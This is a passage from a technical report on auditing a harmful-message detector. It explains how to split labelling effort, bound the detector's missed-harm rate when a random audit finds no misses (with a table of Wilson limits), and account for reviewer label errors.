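Shang and colleagues also derive the best way to divide a fixed amount of labelling between flagged and unflagged messages. In their email illustration, the best split is about 6 flagged messages for every 100 unflagged, nearly twice the natural proportion. But if a detector near 0.9999 flagged 100,000 messages in the log and missed ten harmful ones, the formula gives one flagged message for every 100,000 unflagged, because almost all of the uncertainty is in the messages the detector passed.

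Their interval for recall uses a normal approximation, which fails here because an audit of this log will usually find no misses. The developer instead needs an upper limit on the rate of misses in the log when the audit finds none. The next table gives the Wilson limit for three sample sizes when reviewers find nothing harmful.

| Unflagged messages labelled, none harmful | Limit on misses in the log | Lower bound on detection rate |
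|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 3,800 | 0.963 |
| 100,000 | about 380 | 0.996 |
| 1,000,000 | about 38 | 0.9996 |

Most developers could carry out an audit of the size in the first row, and perhaps the second. An audit of that size can expose a detector whose real rate is 0.95, the kind of failure Young and Wang's group found, but it is too small to confirm a rate of 0.9999.

Developers can find more misses for the same effort by searching where misses are likely, for instance among messages that scored just below the threshold or that a second detector flagged. To get a bound, they must still sample the remaining messages at random, because both detectors may have missed the same ones. The remaining messages are nearly the whole log, so this sample must be almost as large as one drawn from the whole log.

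Label errors matter again at this scale. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in 100,000 harmless messages as harmful will report ten misses in a sample of a million that contains none. When the sample is scaled up to the log, those ten errors add 99 misses to an estimate whose true value is ten. Correcting them takes little work, because a second reviewer only has to check the few messages that the first one marked. Finding harmful messages that the first reviewer passed takes much more work, because someone would have to read the whole sample again.
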